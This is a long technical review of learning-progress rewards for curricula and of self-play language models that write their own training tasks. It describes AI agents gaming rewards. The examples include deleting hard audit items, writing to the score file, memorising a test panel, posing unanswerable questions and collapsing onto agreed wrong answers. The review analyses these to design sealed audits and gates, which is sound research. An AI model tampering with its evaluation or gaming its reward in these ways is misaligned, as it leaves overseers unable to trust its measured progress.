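Each of those attributes passed the check by luck. By a rough calculation, the average one favoured the correct label by about 0.015 standard deviations on the test half. Over 500 attributes, this adds up to about a third of a standard deviation, enough for the vote to be right 63% of the time. On fresh data, this advantage disappears and accuracy returns to 50%.

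### Why this doesn't contradict the theorem

The threshold of 1.64 is the paper's value for 2Δ_n, so an excess of 3.24 looks like a counterexample to the finite-panel theorem. The explanation below is a reconstruction from the published numbers.

For 8,000 models fixed in advance, a panel of 200 items, a loss cap of 4.605 and 95% confidence, the Hoeffding formula gives

2Δ_n = 2 × 4.605 × √(ln 320,000 / 400) = 1.64

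This matches the threshold exactly, which suggests that it counts one model per query. But the attacker chose each model in response to earlier scores, so the formula has to cover every model the attacker might have reached. One model per query would be the right count if the attacker had written down all 8,000 models before seeing a score.

Dwork and colleagues give a way to count the models an agent could reach. If the agent makes no random choices, its starting point and the scores it has received determine everything it does. (If it does make random choices, the argument applies separately to each possible outcome of those choices.) Scores that contain k bits in total can take at most 2^k values, so they can lead the agent to at most 2^k different next models. If each of those models, taken alone, would have a probability β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the model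 the agent actually reaches gets one is at most 2^k · β.

With N = 2^k, the Hoeffding formula permits an excess of 3.24 on this panel after about 66 bits of feedback. If each of the 8,000 scores revealed just one bit, the attacker would have 8,000 bits, and the formula would provide no guarantee. So Δ_n was at least 1.62 in this experiment, not 0.82, and the theorem holds.

For a fixed Δ_n, the bound still doesn't grow with the number of steps, but more steps with feedback usually mean more reachable models and a larger Δ_n.

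A larger panel helps. The attacker won with every seed when the panel had 800 items or fewer, and with none when it had 3,200 or more. A version of the attack on the full-scale grid-puzzle panel also stayed below the threshold.

### Giving away less

The designer can also release less information. Mittal and Gupta tried four ways of doing this against the same attack:

| What the designer releases | Excess of measured over true progress |
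|---|---|
| Every score, from the same panel | 3.24 |
| Scores from fresh subsamples | 1.37 |
| Scores through the Ladder | 0.00 |
| Rounded scores | 0.00 |
| A single score | 0.00 |

All four defences count as successes in the paper because their excess stays below 1.64 nats. That threshold is generous for fresh subsamples, whose excess of 1.37 nats is nearly twice the total audit progress of 0.73 in the separate grid-puzzle comparison. New items also weaken the telescoping sum, which relies on the same items throughout. If the designer occasionally replaces the panel and never compares scores across panels, the rewards telescope within each panel, but each panel adds its own 2Δ_n to the possible excess.

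In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a public leaderboard for machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly and see their scores. The leaderboard releases a new score, rounded, only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again. If losses run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, an entrant can set only about ten new records. Blum and Hardt's counting method then gives fewer than 2^220 possible score histories over 8,000 submissions, compared with 2^8,000 if every score revealed one bit.

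Even 2^220 is too many for the Hoeffding formula to give a useful guarantee with 200 items, so the excess of 0.00 is an experimental result that the theory doesn't predict. Perhaps no single step of the attack exceeded the margin, in which case the attacker learned nothing from its scores.

When the reward is computed from the Ladder's scores, it is never negative, because the Ladder reports only the best loss so far. A model whose loss cycles between 0.7 and 0.5 earns 0.2 the first time the loss falls and nothing after that, so the agent can't profit from repeated forgetting. But the agent also keeps the 0.2 if the model finishes at 0.7. The total reward reflects the best model reached, so the designer should save that model instead of using the last one.

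Entrants can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an agent that train in parallel and share their scores would presumably count as separate accounts, so a hundred copies might need a panel a hundred times as large.

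Rounding the reported scores works only if the rounding is coarse enough. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that succeeds whenever the rounding step is no larger than about 1/√n, the typical size of chance variation in a score on n test items. For 4,000 items that is about 0.016, but the competition site Kaggle rounded to 0.00001. Under this attack, the error in Kaggle's reported scores grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions.

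Rounding the rewards can also let the agent inflate its total. The rewards still telescope if the designer rounds each loss before subtracting. But if the designer rounds each reward to the nearest 0.1, the agent gets no penalty when the loss rises in ten steps of 0.04, because each change rounds to zero. The agent then earns 0.4 when the loss drops back in a single step, and it can repeat the cycle.

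Releasing a single score at the end gives the agent nothing to exploit, but it also gives the agent no guidance during training.

Dwork and colleagues' own defence, Thresholdout, compares a model's average score on the training data with its average on the held-back test. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they are far apart, the analyst sees the test score with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst gets no more answers. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

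An agent that picks its own data would use up this budget quickly, because its training data can differ from the audit for reasons unrelated to overfitting. For example, the weather model's loss on deserts is a poor guide to its loss worldwide. The designer could instead draw two panels from Q, score the agent freely on one, and use the other only to check those scores. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee covers this setup, since the first set of estimates can come from any source.

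Reusing a test does not always lead to overfitting. Blum and Hardt found little sign of it in a Kaggle competition with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions, even though Kaggle had released precise scores. But that averages only about nine submissions per team, whereas an agent that receives an audit reward at every step may see thousands of scores, and its training algorithm uses all of them to optimize the agent for higher reward.

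### Keeping the agent away from the test

Mittal and Gupta say one limitation of their guarantee is that it requires an audit the agent can't alter. Their theorem describes what follows if the audit stays sealed, but doesn't provide a way to keep it sealed.

Suppose an audit panel has 1,000 items, and the model's loss is 3 on 100 of them and 0.5 on the rest, an average of 0.75. An agent that can delete the 100 hard items lowers the measured loss to 0.5 and earns a reward of 0.25 without learning anything. If it can write to the file where the system records its scores, it can give itself any reward. An agent that can only read the panel can add the items to its training data and memorise them, as in the 24-item experiment. A designer can cause the same problem by accidentally leaving copies of panel items in the data the agent can choose.

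Even when the files are protected, the agent can influence the audit if the designer keeps drawing new items from a world that the agent affects. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender changed which users stayed on the service. If its audit consisted of whoever was using the service that day, it could lower its audit loss by driving away the users it found hard to predict. An audit fixed before training began would still include those users.

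## What does a sealed score cost, and what does it fail to see?

A sealed score can be noisy, slow to reward groundwork and computationally demanding, and it covers only what the designer put in the audit. Several of these objections come from Graves and colleagues, who tested something close to audit progress in 2017 and preferred a stream score.

### The 2017 comparison

Two of their signals work like self prediction gain, except that the agent doesn't choose where the fresh sample x′ comes from:

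- **Target prediction gain** draws x′ from the final task, for designers who care only about that one.
- **Mean prediction gain** draws x′ from a task picked at random, for designers who care about the average over all tasks.

Unlike an audit panel, x′ changes at every step, so the sampling errors don't cancel when the rewards are added up.

Graves and colleagues warned that target prediction gain tends to have high variance. They also thought it defeated the purpose of a curriculum, because early in training the model can't improve on the hard final task and should practise a task it can master. Mean prediction gain has additional variance from the random choice of task.

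| Tasks | Prediction gain | Self prediction gain | Target or mean prediction gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible-style text from 11 sources | Moved slowly towards structured text | Same | Same (target) |
| 169 copying tasks | Somewhat faster than random choice | Same | Same (target) |
| 20 types of question (bAbI) | Clearly better than random choice | Better, but by less | No better than random choice (mean) |

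Target prediction gain beat random choice on the copying tasks, though they should have been hard for it. A network that trained only on the final task, repeating a sequence of length 13 thirteen times, learned nothing. Target prediction gain probably succeeded because training on easier tasks immediately helped with the final one. In runs with another signal, the loss fell on many tasks that weren't the focus of training.

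The variance problem depends partly on sample size. In the grid-puzzle experiment, audit loss fell by about 0.00015 nats per step. Suppose one update changes the loss on individual items by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.1. A sample of 32 items then estimates the mean change with a typical error of 0.018, over a hundred times the per-step fall. A panel of 16,384 items reduces the error to 0.0008, which is still five times that fall, so a scheduler would have to average over many steps.

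### Did the biased score really do best?

In 2017, Graves and colleagues called prediction gain the most consistent signal for ordinary training. For variational training, which learns a distribution over each weight, the best signal rewarded growing complexity in the weights. They also found random choice surprisingly hard to beat. Glover and Hokamp (2019) slightly overstate these results in *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning* when they write that prediction gain "generally leads to the best performance".

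Glover and Hokamp's own results were less favourable when they trained a language model on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark. Choosing tasks by prediction gain gave an average score of 78.9, compared with 79.1 for choosing at random. In their early experiments, maximising prediction gain did not correlate well with a lower average loss.

Results in speech recognition were mixed too. Kuznetsova, Kumar and Tyers (2021) trained a model on 7,131 short recordings of Tatar speech in *A Bandit Approach to Curriculum Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition*. With one bandit algorithm, the word error rate was 86.5% for prediction gain and 85.2% for self prediction gain. With another, prediction gain's error rate was 0.15 points lower. The first algorithm picked the noisier recordings first when rewarded with prediction gain, as prediction gain's bias towards variance would suggest. But this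 was a weak test of self prediction gain, because the published formula compares the loss on one batch before the update with the loss on a different batch afterwards, so any difference in difficulty between the two counts as progress.

A biased stream score can work well when the set of tasks is fixed, the designer cares about all of them and little of the data is random. Progress on any task then improves the designer's average, unless the model forgets something else. The bAbI tasks fit this description, so experiments on them couldn't reveal much stream leakage.

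### What newer schedulers reward

The 2017 experiments used small recurrent networks. *DynamixSFT* (Shin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure related to prediction gain to divide a language model's training among 16 or 19 datasets of example requests and answers. Its scheduler periodically tries one update on each dataset and measures the relative fall in loss on that dataset's own examples.

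With an 8-billion-parameter model and the larger collection, this method averaged 63.1 on ten benchmarks. Sampling in proportion to dataset size scored 61.6. MultiUAT and MultiDDS, which the paper describes as needing a validation set, scored 61.6 and 61.7.

This is good evidence that a stream score can be useful, but the scheduler also multiplies its preferences by the collection's original proportions. When Shin and colleagues removed those proportions in a test on a smaller model, the average fell from 27.7 to 25.9, below the 26.7 for proportional sampling. The proportions contain some of the information an audit would supply, because the people who assembled the collection had already decided roughly how much each dataset should count.

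Other schedulers choose problems for reinforcement learning. The model answers each problem several times, and a checker gives each answer 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) starts from the view that a curriculum should maximise final performance on test data, but its scheduler is rewarded with the average size of the advantage. For a problem with success rate p, *Actor-Curator* (2026) gives this as

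average absolute advantage = 2√(p(1 − p))

The value is 1 when p is 50% and 0.6 when p is 10% or 90%. It is a sensible estimate of how much the model could learn from a problem, but it doesn't measure whether the model learned anything. If a broken checker marked answers at random, p would stay at 50% and the problem would keep the maximum score indefinitely.

In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) distinguish between how strong a learning signal the chosen problems give, how widely the problems cover the problem space, and how relevant they are to the final evaluation. The researchers found that the three are not interchangeable, and they propose a variant of their scheduler that favours problems related to the target.

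*PAC* (2026) combines the advantage with a measure of progress. Without the progress measure, its scheduler kept favouring logic puzzles on which the model had nearly stopped improving, and results on two maths benchmarks got worse. Without the advantage, accuracy fell on the benchmarks where gains were slow and the progress estimates were noisier. So the variance that worried Graves and colleagues also affects progress scores in current systems.

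### A skill that earns nothing at first

Suppose an audit consists of long multiplication problems. Solving them takes two skills, recalling times tables and carrying digits, and the model needs ten steps of practice to learn each one. Neither skill helps without the other. The agent can also practise neat layout, which lowers the audit loss by 0.001 per step.

| Practice | Audit loss | Total reward |
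|---|---|---|
| Times tables for 10 steps | 2.0 → 2.0 | 0 |
| Then carrying for 10 steps | 2.0 → 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Or layout for 20 steps | 2.0 → 1.98 | 0.02 |

The total reward is correct in every case, but some of it comes too late to be useful. A greedy learner that tries times tables earns nothing and switches to layout. Starting with carrying doesn't help either. Even if the agent happens to learn both skills, a simple bandit credits only carrying, so the agent still has no reason to practise times tables. The best argument for stream-scored progress is that it would have rewarded times tables from the start.

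The audit could instead cover all the tasks, as mean prediction gain does. If times-table questions made up a quarter of the audit, and their loss fell from 2.0 to 0.2 over the ten steps, practising them would earn 0.045 per step. But the designer has to know which stepping stones to include, and each one counts for less as the list grows. If times tables were one of 169 equally weighted tasks, practising them would earn only about 0.001 per step.

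Another option is to wait longer before scoring. If the agent commits to 20 steps at a time, a block that covers both skills earns the full 1.8. But such a block is hard to find, because with 169 tasks there are 28,561 ordered pairs to try.

Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, using problems that a language model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. A teacher model wrote sets of 64 practice problems, and a student trained on each set for ten updates. The teacher's reward was the change in the student's accuracy on 64 of the hard problems, averaged over parallel training runs to reduce noise. Sundaram and colleagues report a fourfold improvement in single-attempt accuracy on hard problems from the MATH benchmark, and better results than rewards that don't measure progress on real problems. This is strong evidence that a distant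 target can guide a curriculum, at least when the model already knows enough to write useful exercises.

Their method could still fail to reward progress on the times tables. After each test, the student returns to its earlier state unless the teacher's recent rewards have averaged more than 0.01. A practice set that taught only times tables would earn the teacher no reward, and the student would lose what it had learned.

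A third reply is to reserve some practice for exploration, regardless of reward. Graves and colleagues chose tasks at random on 5% of steps. With 169 tasks, those random choices reach each task only about once every 3,380 steps, which is too rare to learn a skill that takes ten steps to learn and fades between visits. A larger share would help, but the agent would spend more time on useless tasks.

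### The reward and the scheduler

Mittal and Gupta separate the reward, which measures whether training helped, from the scheduler, which uses the rewards to decide what to practise next. Their scheduler is EXP3, a bandit algorithm that gives each of K sources a weight w and picks source j with probability

p_j = (1 − γ) · w_j / (sum of all weights) + γ/K

The term γ/K guarantees every source a minimum probability of being picked. After a reward r, EXP3 multiplies the chosen source's weight by exp(η · r/p_j), where p_j is the probability of picking that source and η controls how fast the weights change. Dividing by p_j compensates for the scheduler picking some sources less often.

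Suppose the agent can choose between the fair coin, whose prediction gain is 0.125 nats per toss, and a useful skill, whose gain is 0.01 nats per step. It chooses using EXP3 with η = 0.1 and γ = 0.05. If the rewards stay constant, after 1,000 steps the coin's weight is roughly 100,000 times that of the skill, and the coin gets 97.5% of the training. Random choice would have given the coin only 50%, so the model is worse off even though EXP3 correctly favored the larger reward.

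If the audit reward is instead 0.01 for the skill and zero for the coin, the skill gets about 72% of the training after 1,000 steps and 97% after 5,000.

A poor scheduler can also waste a good reward. When *PAC* used a simpler scheduler, the logic puzzles' share of training collapsed as soon as maths and code looked more valuable, and nothing brought the scheduler back to them. That version had the lowest puzzle accuracy of those tested.

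Designers also have to be careful about how they rescale the reward before passing it to the scheduler. Graves and colleagues map rewards below the 20th percentile of past rewards to −1 and those above the 80th to 1, and scale the rest linearly in between. Suppose these cut-offs are −0.1 and 0.1, and the audit loss rises by 0.5 in one step, then falls back in ten steps of 0.05. The raw rewards cancel, but after rescaling the agent loses 1 and gains 5. Dividing every reward by the same constant would avoid this.

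### The price of evaluation

The audit loss after one update is also the loss before the next, so each score needs only one new evaluation of the panel. By the rule of thumb that Shin and colleagues use, evaluating a batch takes about a third as much computation as training on it. With training batches of 128 items of similar length, the added cost would be:

| Panel size | Scored every step | Scored every 50 steps |
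|---|---|---|
| 512 items | +133% | +2.7% |
| 16,384 items | +4,267% | +85% |

Mittal and Gupta also describe a version that tries an update on every source before choosing one. With 32 sources and the larger panel, a single decision would take as much compute as about 1,400 training steps.

The obvious way to reduce the overhead is to score less often. The rewards still telescope if each one is the change in score since the last scored model, and the agent has fewer scores from which to learn the panel. But the scheduler then has to work out which of the steps since the last score helped. Shin and colleagues found that updating their sampling policy every 50 steps worked best. They suggest that shorter intervals can make the policy unstable, and longer ones made it slow to adapt.

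Stream scores can require much less computation. Shin and colleagues put their overhead at 12.7%, compared with 380% for MultiUAT and 760% for MultiDDS, but they count only one evaluation per dataset. Including the trial update and a second evaluation would raise the overhead to about 51%, still far below the other two.

### Who chooses the audit?

All of this assumes that the designer can specify Q. In the three-room maze from the LPM experiments, an audit could sample evenly from the 2,176 reachable states because the researchers had built the maze. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building has no such list. Its designer could use records from similar buildings, but these may leave out whatever is new about this one. If the designer used the robot's own history instead, Q would depend on the robot's choices. Graves and colleagues saw it as an advantage that stream scores work where external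 evaluation is difficult. The designer can add new panels as the robot makes discoveries, but each panel needs a separate error allowance, and the robot gets no reward for a discovery until somebody adds it.

The choice of test can determine which training data looks best. Shin and colleagues split a collection into thirds by how well another model predicted the text, then trained a model on each third.

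| Training data | Knowledge and reasoning | Code and maths |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest to predict | 29.6 | 20.0 |
| Easiest to predict | 28.5 | 22.3 |

An audit of knowledge and reasoning would favour the first set, and an audit of code and maths would favour the second.

The reward also depends on how much weight the audit gives each kind of data. Suppose 99% of a speech recogniser's audit is English and 1% is Tatar. An update that lowers the English loss by 0.01 nats and raises the Tatar loss by 0.5 nats still earns a reward of 0.0049. If the audit contains no Tatar, changes in the agent's Tatar performance have no effect on its reward.

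The designer also chooses the measure of error. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 99% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. Its log-loss is 1.389 nats. If it lowers its confidence to 70%, its loss falls to 0.611 and the agent earns a progress reward of 0.778, although the model's answers haven't changed. Mittal and Gupta confirmed that rescaling a model's confidence changed its log-loss but not its accuracy with all 20 random seeds. Such a change helps only those who use the probabilities.

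Mittal and Gupta state that their guarantee doesn't certify that the audit covers everything a deployer cares about, or that an agent that satisfies it is safe. A broader audit would catch more but take more resources and reward each skill less. The designer can also run separate tests that never feed into the reward, such as a monthly check on Tatar. The agent wouldn't learn from these tests, but they could reveal harm that the audit misses.

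## Do language models that write their own training tasks show the same failures?

Language models that write their own training tasks show the same failures to some extent. Some have filled their training data with unanswerable or repetitive questions, and a few have ended up worse than they began. But most of these systems reward the task-writer for difficulty, so they are closer to an agent with a prediction-error reward than to one with a progress reward.

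In this kind of training, called self-play, a proposer writes tasks and a solver answers them. The two can be separate copies of a language model or one model with two prompts, and reinforcement learning trains both. The proposer decides what the solver trains on, so its tasks form a stream. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, likewise call the process a "self-synthetic data stream". They point out that it works more like an automatic curriculum than a contest like chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss.

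### How proposers earn their reward

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write and solve puzzles about short Python programs. Each puzzle involves a program, its input and its output, and the solver has to work out a missing part from the rest. Python runs the program, so the system can check answers without asking the model. To score a new puzzle, the system has the solver attempt it several times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, then

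proposer's reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without an outside check. Their proposer writes maths questions, the solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which the system treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, then

uncertainty reward = 1 − 2 · |p − 0.5|

The system subtracts a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch, and sets any negative result to zero. The solver then trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers matched.

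| Matching answers out of ten | Absolute Zero | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues write that their model proposes tasks that maximise its own learning progress, but they calculate the reward for proposing a task only from the solver's success rate before it trains on that task. The reward is therefore at best a prediction of progress. They also write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but their formula gives the highest reward to tasks that the solver almost always fails.

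Both systems nevertheless improved their models. Absolute Zero raised the average maths score of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although it trained them only on code. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seven maths benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. With questions from an untrained proposer, the average rose only to 44.4.

### A question with no answer

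Suppose R-Zero's proposer writes, "I tossed a coin this morning. Which side came up?" If the solver answers heads five times and tails five times, the question earns the maximum uncertainty reward of 1. It also passes the filter, which accepts counts between three and seven. The system then picks one of the tied answers, such as heads, as the label and trains the solver to give it, which teaches the solver nothing about how the coin landed.

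Huang and colleagues justify the reward with a lower bound on the solver's distance from an optimal solver. The bound is p(1 − p)/(2β²), where β is a constant of the training method, and it is largest when p is 0.5. But an optimal solver here always matches the label, so on the coin question the solver can only learn to say heads.

Unlike a noisy TV, the coin question stops producing reward once the solver always says heads, because all ten answers then agree. The proposer then has to find another question without an answer. A system that checks answers by running programs can still have the noisy-TV problem. If a program prints a random bit, the solver will be right about half the time however long it trains, and under Absolute Zero's formula the proposer will keep receiving a reward of about 0.5 unless a filter rejects the program.

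### Labels that get worse

Huang and colleagues took 200 questions from each of R-Zero's first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. By that standard, 79% of the labels were right in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder. The first-round solver got 59% of first-round questions right, but only 47% of third-round questions.

GPT-4o may have made more mistakes on the harder questions, in which case the labels were more accurate than these figures suggest. Even so, rewarding a solver for matching these labels increasingly meant rewarding wrong answers. The maths average still rose in every round, so the wrong labels had not yet done visible harm.

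Some evidence suggests that such gains don't last. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), a model that repeatedly trained on its own labels improved from 45.3 to 50.6 in three rounds, but further rounds helped little or made it worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that label errors had accumulated.

### Removing the filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a system depends on its filter, which they call a gate. They used a 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The proposer wrote Python programs, and the solver had to predict what they would print. With the gate on, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, anything the system could parse went in.

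They also varied both rewards. The proposer earned 1 minus the solver's success rate over eight attempts. In some runs, an attempt succeeded if it matched the program's true output, and in others if it matched the output the proposer had claimed. The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for giving consistent answers. In the second case, it answered each task 16 times, and an answer that appeared k times earned k/16. If all 16 answers were "7", each earned the full reward, even if the program printed something else.

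They ran seven of the eight possible combinations and repeated them in a small artificial language described below. The scores are accuracy on test tasks.

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Gate | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
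| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |
| *Before training* | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

In Python, every model improved with the gate and collapsed without it. The same happened when Pu and colleagues tested the models on writing code and on working out a program's input from its output.

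The ungated models failed in two ways. In the first, solvers rewarded for agreement converged on a single answer, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps, their reward exceeded their accuracy on the training tasks by nearly 1.0, the largest gap possible. This closely resembles stream leakage, because the reward rose to its maximum while test accuracy fell from 14% to below 1%.

Solvers rewarded for giving a program's true output failed because many programs no longer had a stable output. The pool filled with programs whose output depended on Python's hash ordering (which can change from run to run), on how Python displays decimal numbers, or on side effects. The proposer's reward encouraged such programs because it rose as the solver's success rate fell. Of the failures in these experiments, this one is the closest to the noisy-TV problem.

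The artificial language, used as a control, has 15 operators and two integer variables, and any expression the interpreter accepts evaluates to exactly one integer. Without the gate, solvers judged by the true output stayed near their starting accuracy of 0.53, while those judged by agreement fell well below it.

Pu and colleagues also report that when the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, a proposer judged by true outputs sped up the collapse. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, which make agreement easier. But elsewhere they argue that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. These explanations conflict unless some further distinction reconciles them, so the cause of the faster collapse is less well established than the fact that it was faster.

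### Loosening the gate

In the version where neither role's reward depended on true outputs, Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the failing programs through.

| Failing programs admitted | Accuracy on output prediction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

The training reward became misleading well before test accuracy fell. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed.

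The collapse at 40% did not show up on a broader, mixed set of tasks, where the model scored 0.329, slightly above its 0.313 before training. If this mixed set had been the sealed audit, the total audit reward would have been +0.016, even though the model had lost almost all of its ability to do the task it was practising.

In another run, the gate stayed strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of failing programs. At step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for a run that kept the strict gate. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result, in which admitting 5% from the start did almost no harm. The timing may matter, but the paper doesn't report how much results vary across repeated runs, so chance could also explain the difference.

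The strict gate worked best, but it didn't keep the model learning indefinitely. Late in training, less than 1% of the proposer's output entered the pool. In the run where both roles were judged by true outputs, the model learned quickly for the first 160 steps. It then learned more slowly while the solver reused old tasks, and stopped learning at about step 440.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

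Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to prevent collapse and that none of the rewards they tested prevents it without one. The Python results strongly support this conclusion. The difference between 0.67 and 0.007 is far too large to be test noise, and it appeared under every combination of rewards they compared.

The results in the control language support a narrower claim. With the gate off, whether the solver stayed near the baseline or fell well below it depended on its reward. Pu and colleagues reply that the language itself served as the gate by giving every accepted expression a definite value. That is reasonable, but it implies that a reward based on true answers can prevent collapse without a separate gate when the tasks have definite answers. It is also uncertain whether the gate helped these solvers. The test had 150 questions, so each score has a standard error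 of about 0.04, and the ungated score of 0.58 is not clearly different from the gated scores of 0.60 to 0.63.

The gate also depends on the truth. Although a solver rewarded for agreement never saw the correct output, the gate had already used Python to remove programs that failed or gave inconsistent results. Domains such as essay writing have no interpreter to do this.

Even in Python, repeatable output doesn't guarantee a useful task. A program that prints a random bit would pass the check half the time, since two runs would match that often. A program that prints one digit of a cryptographic hash of its input would always pass, but the solver could do little better than guess the digit. The gated runs didn't collapse, so such programs were evidently not a serious problem there, but a more capable proposer might find them.

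The study didn't test a reward for progress on a sealed distribution, so we can't tell whether sealed scoring would have prevented the collapse. An audit of output prediction would at least have given the proposer a negative total reward, because accuracy fell by more than 0.13 in all four ungated Python runs. But a gate keeps bad programs out from the start, while this penalty would have come only after the solver had trained on them, and the proposer would have needed time to learn from it.

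### The same questions again

A proposer can also stay within a narrow range of answerable questions. R-Zero penalises repetition, but it compares each question only with others in the same batch and measures similarity by overlapping words. A question about chickens and rabbits can therefore count as different from one about cars and wheels, even if both need the same calculation.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell over successive rounds while actual repetition rose. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share it judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. The 4-billion-parameter model's maths average peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth, almost back to the original 42.6. An 8-billion-parameter model's average fell less and finished at 53.1, above its original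 49.2.

A question should stop earning reward once the solver has learned it. Repeated questions may have kept earning reward because the solver forgot and relearned them, or because it never mastered them. Huang and colleagues' figures fit the second explanation better, at least early on. The solvers from rounds one, two and three got 59%, 57% and 61% of the first-round questions right, with no clear sign of forgetting or improvement. These figures only cover rounds before the decline began, so forgetting may have played a larger part later.

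Li and colleagues keep a record of past questions and penalise new ones that resemble them. They also translate each question into a short program and compare the programs, which should reveal that the chicken and car questions need the same method. Old questions make up 30% of the solver's training data. With these changes, the smaller model's maths average kept rising for five rounds and reached 52.6. Without the penalty for resembling past questions, it reached only 49.6. This is good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline, although GPT-4o still judged over half of the new questions to be repeats.

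Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, uses a fixed map of the subject instead. His system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing maths problems into 128 groups according to their meaning. It then assigns each new question to the nearest group and gives a bonus for groups that the proposer has neglected:

reward = difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−visits to this group / average visits per group))

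The difficulty score is highest when 75% of the solver's answers agree, and it is zero below 50% or above 90%. A question from a group with no visits earns 6 times its difficulty score, while one from a group with an average number of visits earns 2.84 times its score.

Prism outscored five other systems on six of seven maths benchmarks, and beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on the AMC benchmark. Mishra also changed how each round's proposer starts, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. *OpenSIR* (2025) tested a diversity reward more directly by removing it. The number of distinct concepts in the questions fell from 5,914 to 3,328, and the maths score fell from 29.6 to 26.8.

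The proposer can't alter Prism's map, just as it can't alter a sealed audit. But the map records only where questions fall, so the proposer can earn the bonus for visiting a new area even if the solver learns nothing there.

### Rewarding the student's measured gain

A few systems reward a teacher for its student's performance on separate problems. In *Learning to Teach* (2018), an early example, a teacher model chose training data for a student and could earn its reward from the student's score on a held-back validation set. Audit progress rewards the change in a student's performance rather than its level.

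Sundaram and colleagues come closer to audit progress by rewarding a teacher for its student's gain on hard maths problems that the teacher never sees. The system draws new problems for each round of scoring and tests the student on the same ones before and after practice. It usually undoes the student's training after each test, so the teacher can't earn reward by making the student forget something and then teaching it again.

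For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers in the same way but rewarded them for writing questions of moderate difficulty, much as Absolute Zero does. Both kinds of teacher started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. They then trained new students on the teachers' questions mixed with real hard problems, and tested these students on hard problems that had not been used to reward the teachers or train the students.

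Students that trained only on the real hard problems from the MATH benchmark solved 9.6% of the test problems at least once in 32 attempts. Adding the questions that had helped during the gain-rewarded teacher's training raised this by 9.3 percentage points. Using four times as much computation on the hard problems alone raised it by 2.8 percentage points.

The teachers rewarded for difficulty did worse on average and were less reliable. Some wrote very useful questions, but the students of one of the three made little or no progress on any of the three sets of hard problems. Their questions also became much less varied. The untrained model scored 34.9 on a measure of how many distinct kinds of question a set of 128 contains, while the gain-rewarded teachers scored 32.0 and 34.7 and the difficulty-rewarded teachers scored 10.8. The gain-rewarded teachers kept their questions varied without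 a diversity bonus.

This is the best available evidence that measured gain is a better reward than difficulty for a language model that writes tasks, but it comes from one small model and only three teachers rewarded for difficulty. The untrained model could also write useful questions, and some students trained on them did well. The gain reward mainly made good results more consistent.

The experiment also bears on whether a good reward can replace a gate. Sundaram and colleagues checked the format of each question but not whether it made sense or had the right answer. Of the questions they kept for being helpful, only 63% were well-posed and 33% had a fully correct answer. Teachers rewarded for difficulty gave correct answers 55% of the time, but their questions were less useful. So a stream with many faulty tasks doesn't always cause collapse.

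But the system had a safeguard that Pu and colleagues' ungated runs lacked. It kept a trained student only after good recent gains. This rule worked like a gate, applied to whole sets of questions after the student had tried them.

Research on AI tutors shows why the problems used for scoring have to stay hidden from the teacher. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (2025), the language models that most improved their students' success rate also tended to reveal the solutions. If students are tested on the same problem the tutor is explaining, the tutor can easily produce a gain by giving away the answer. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher on student improvement and gives it a draft solution to each problem, because this helps small models teach. That is sensible for tutoring, but if the same problem were also used for scoring, it would no longer be hidden from the teacher.

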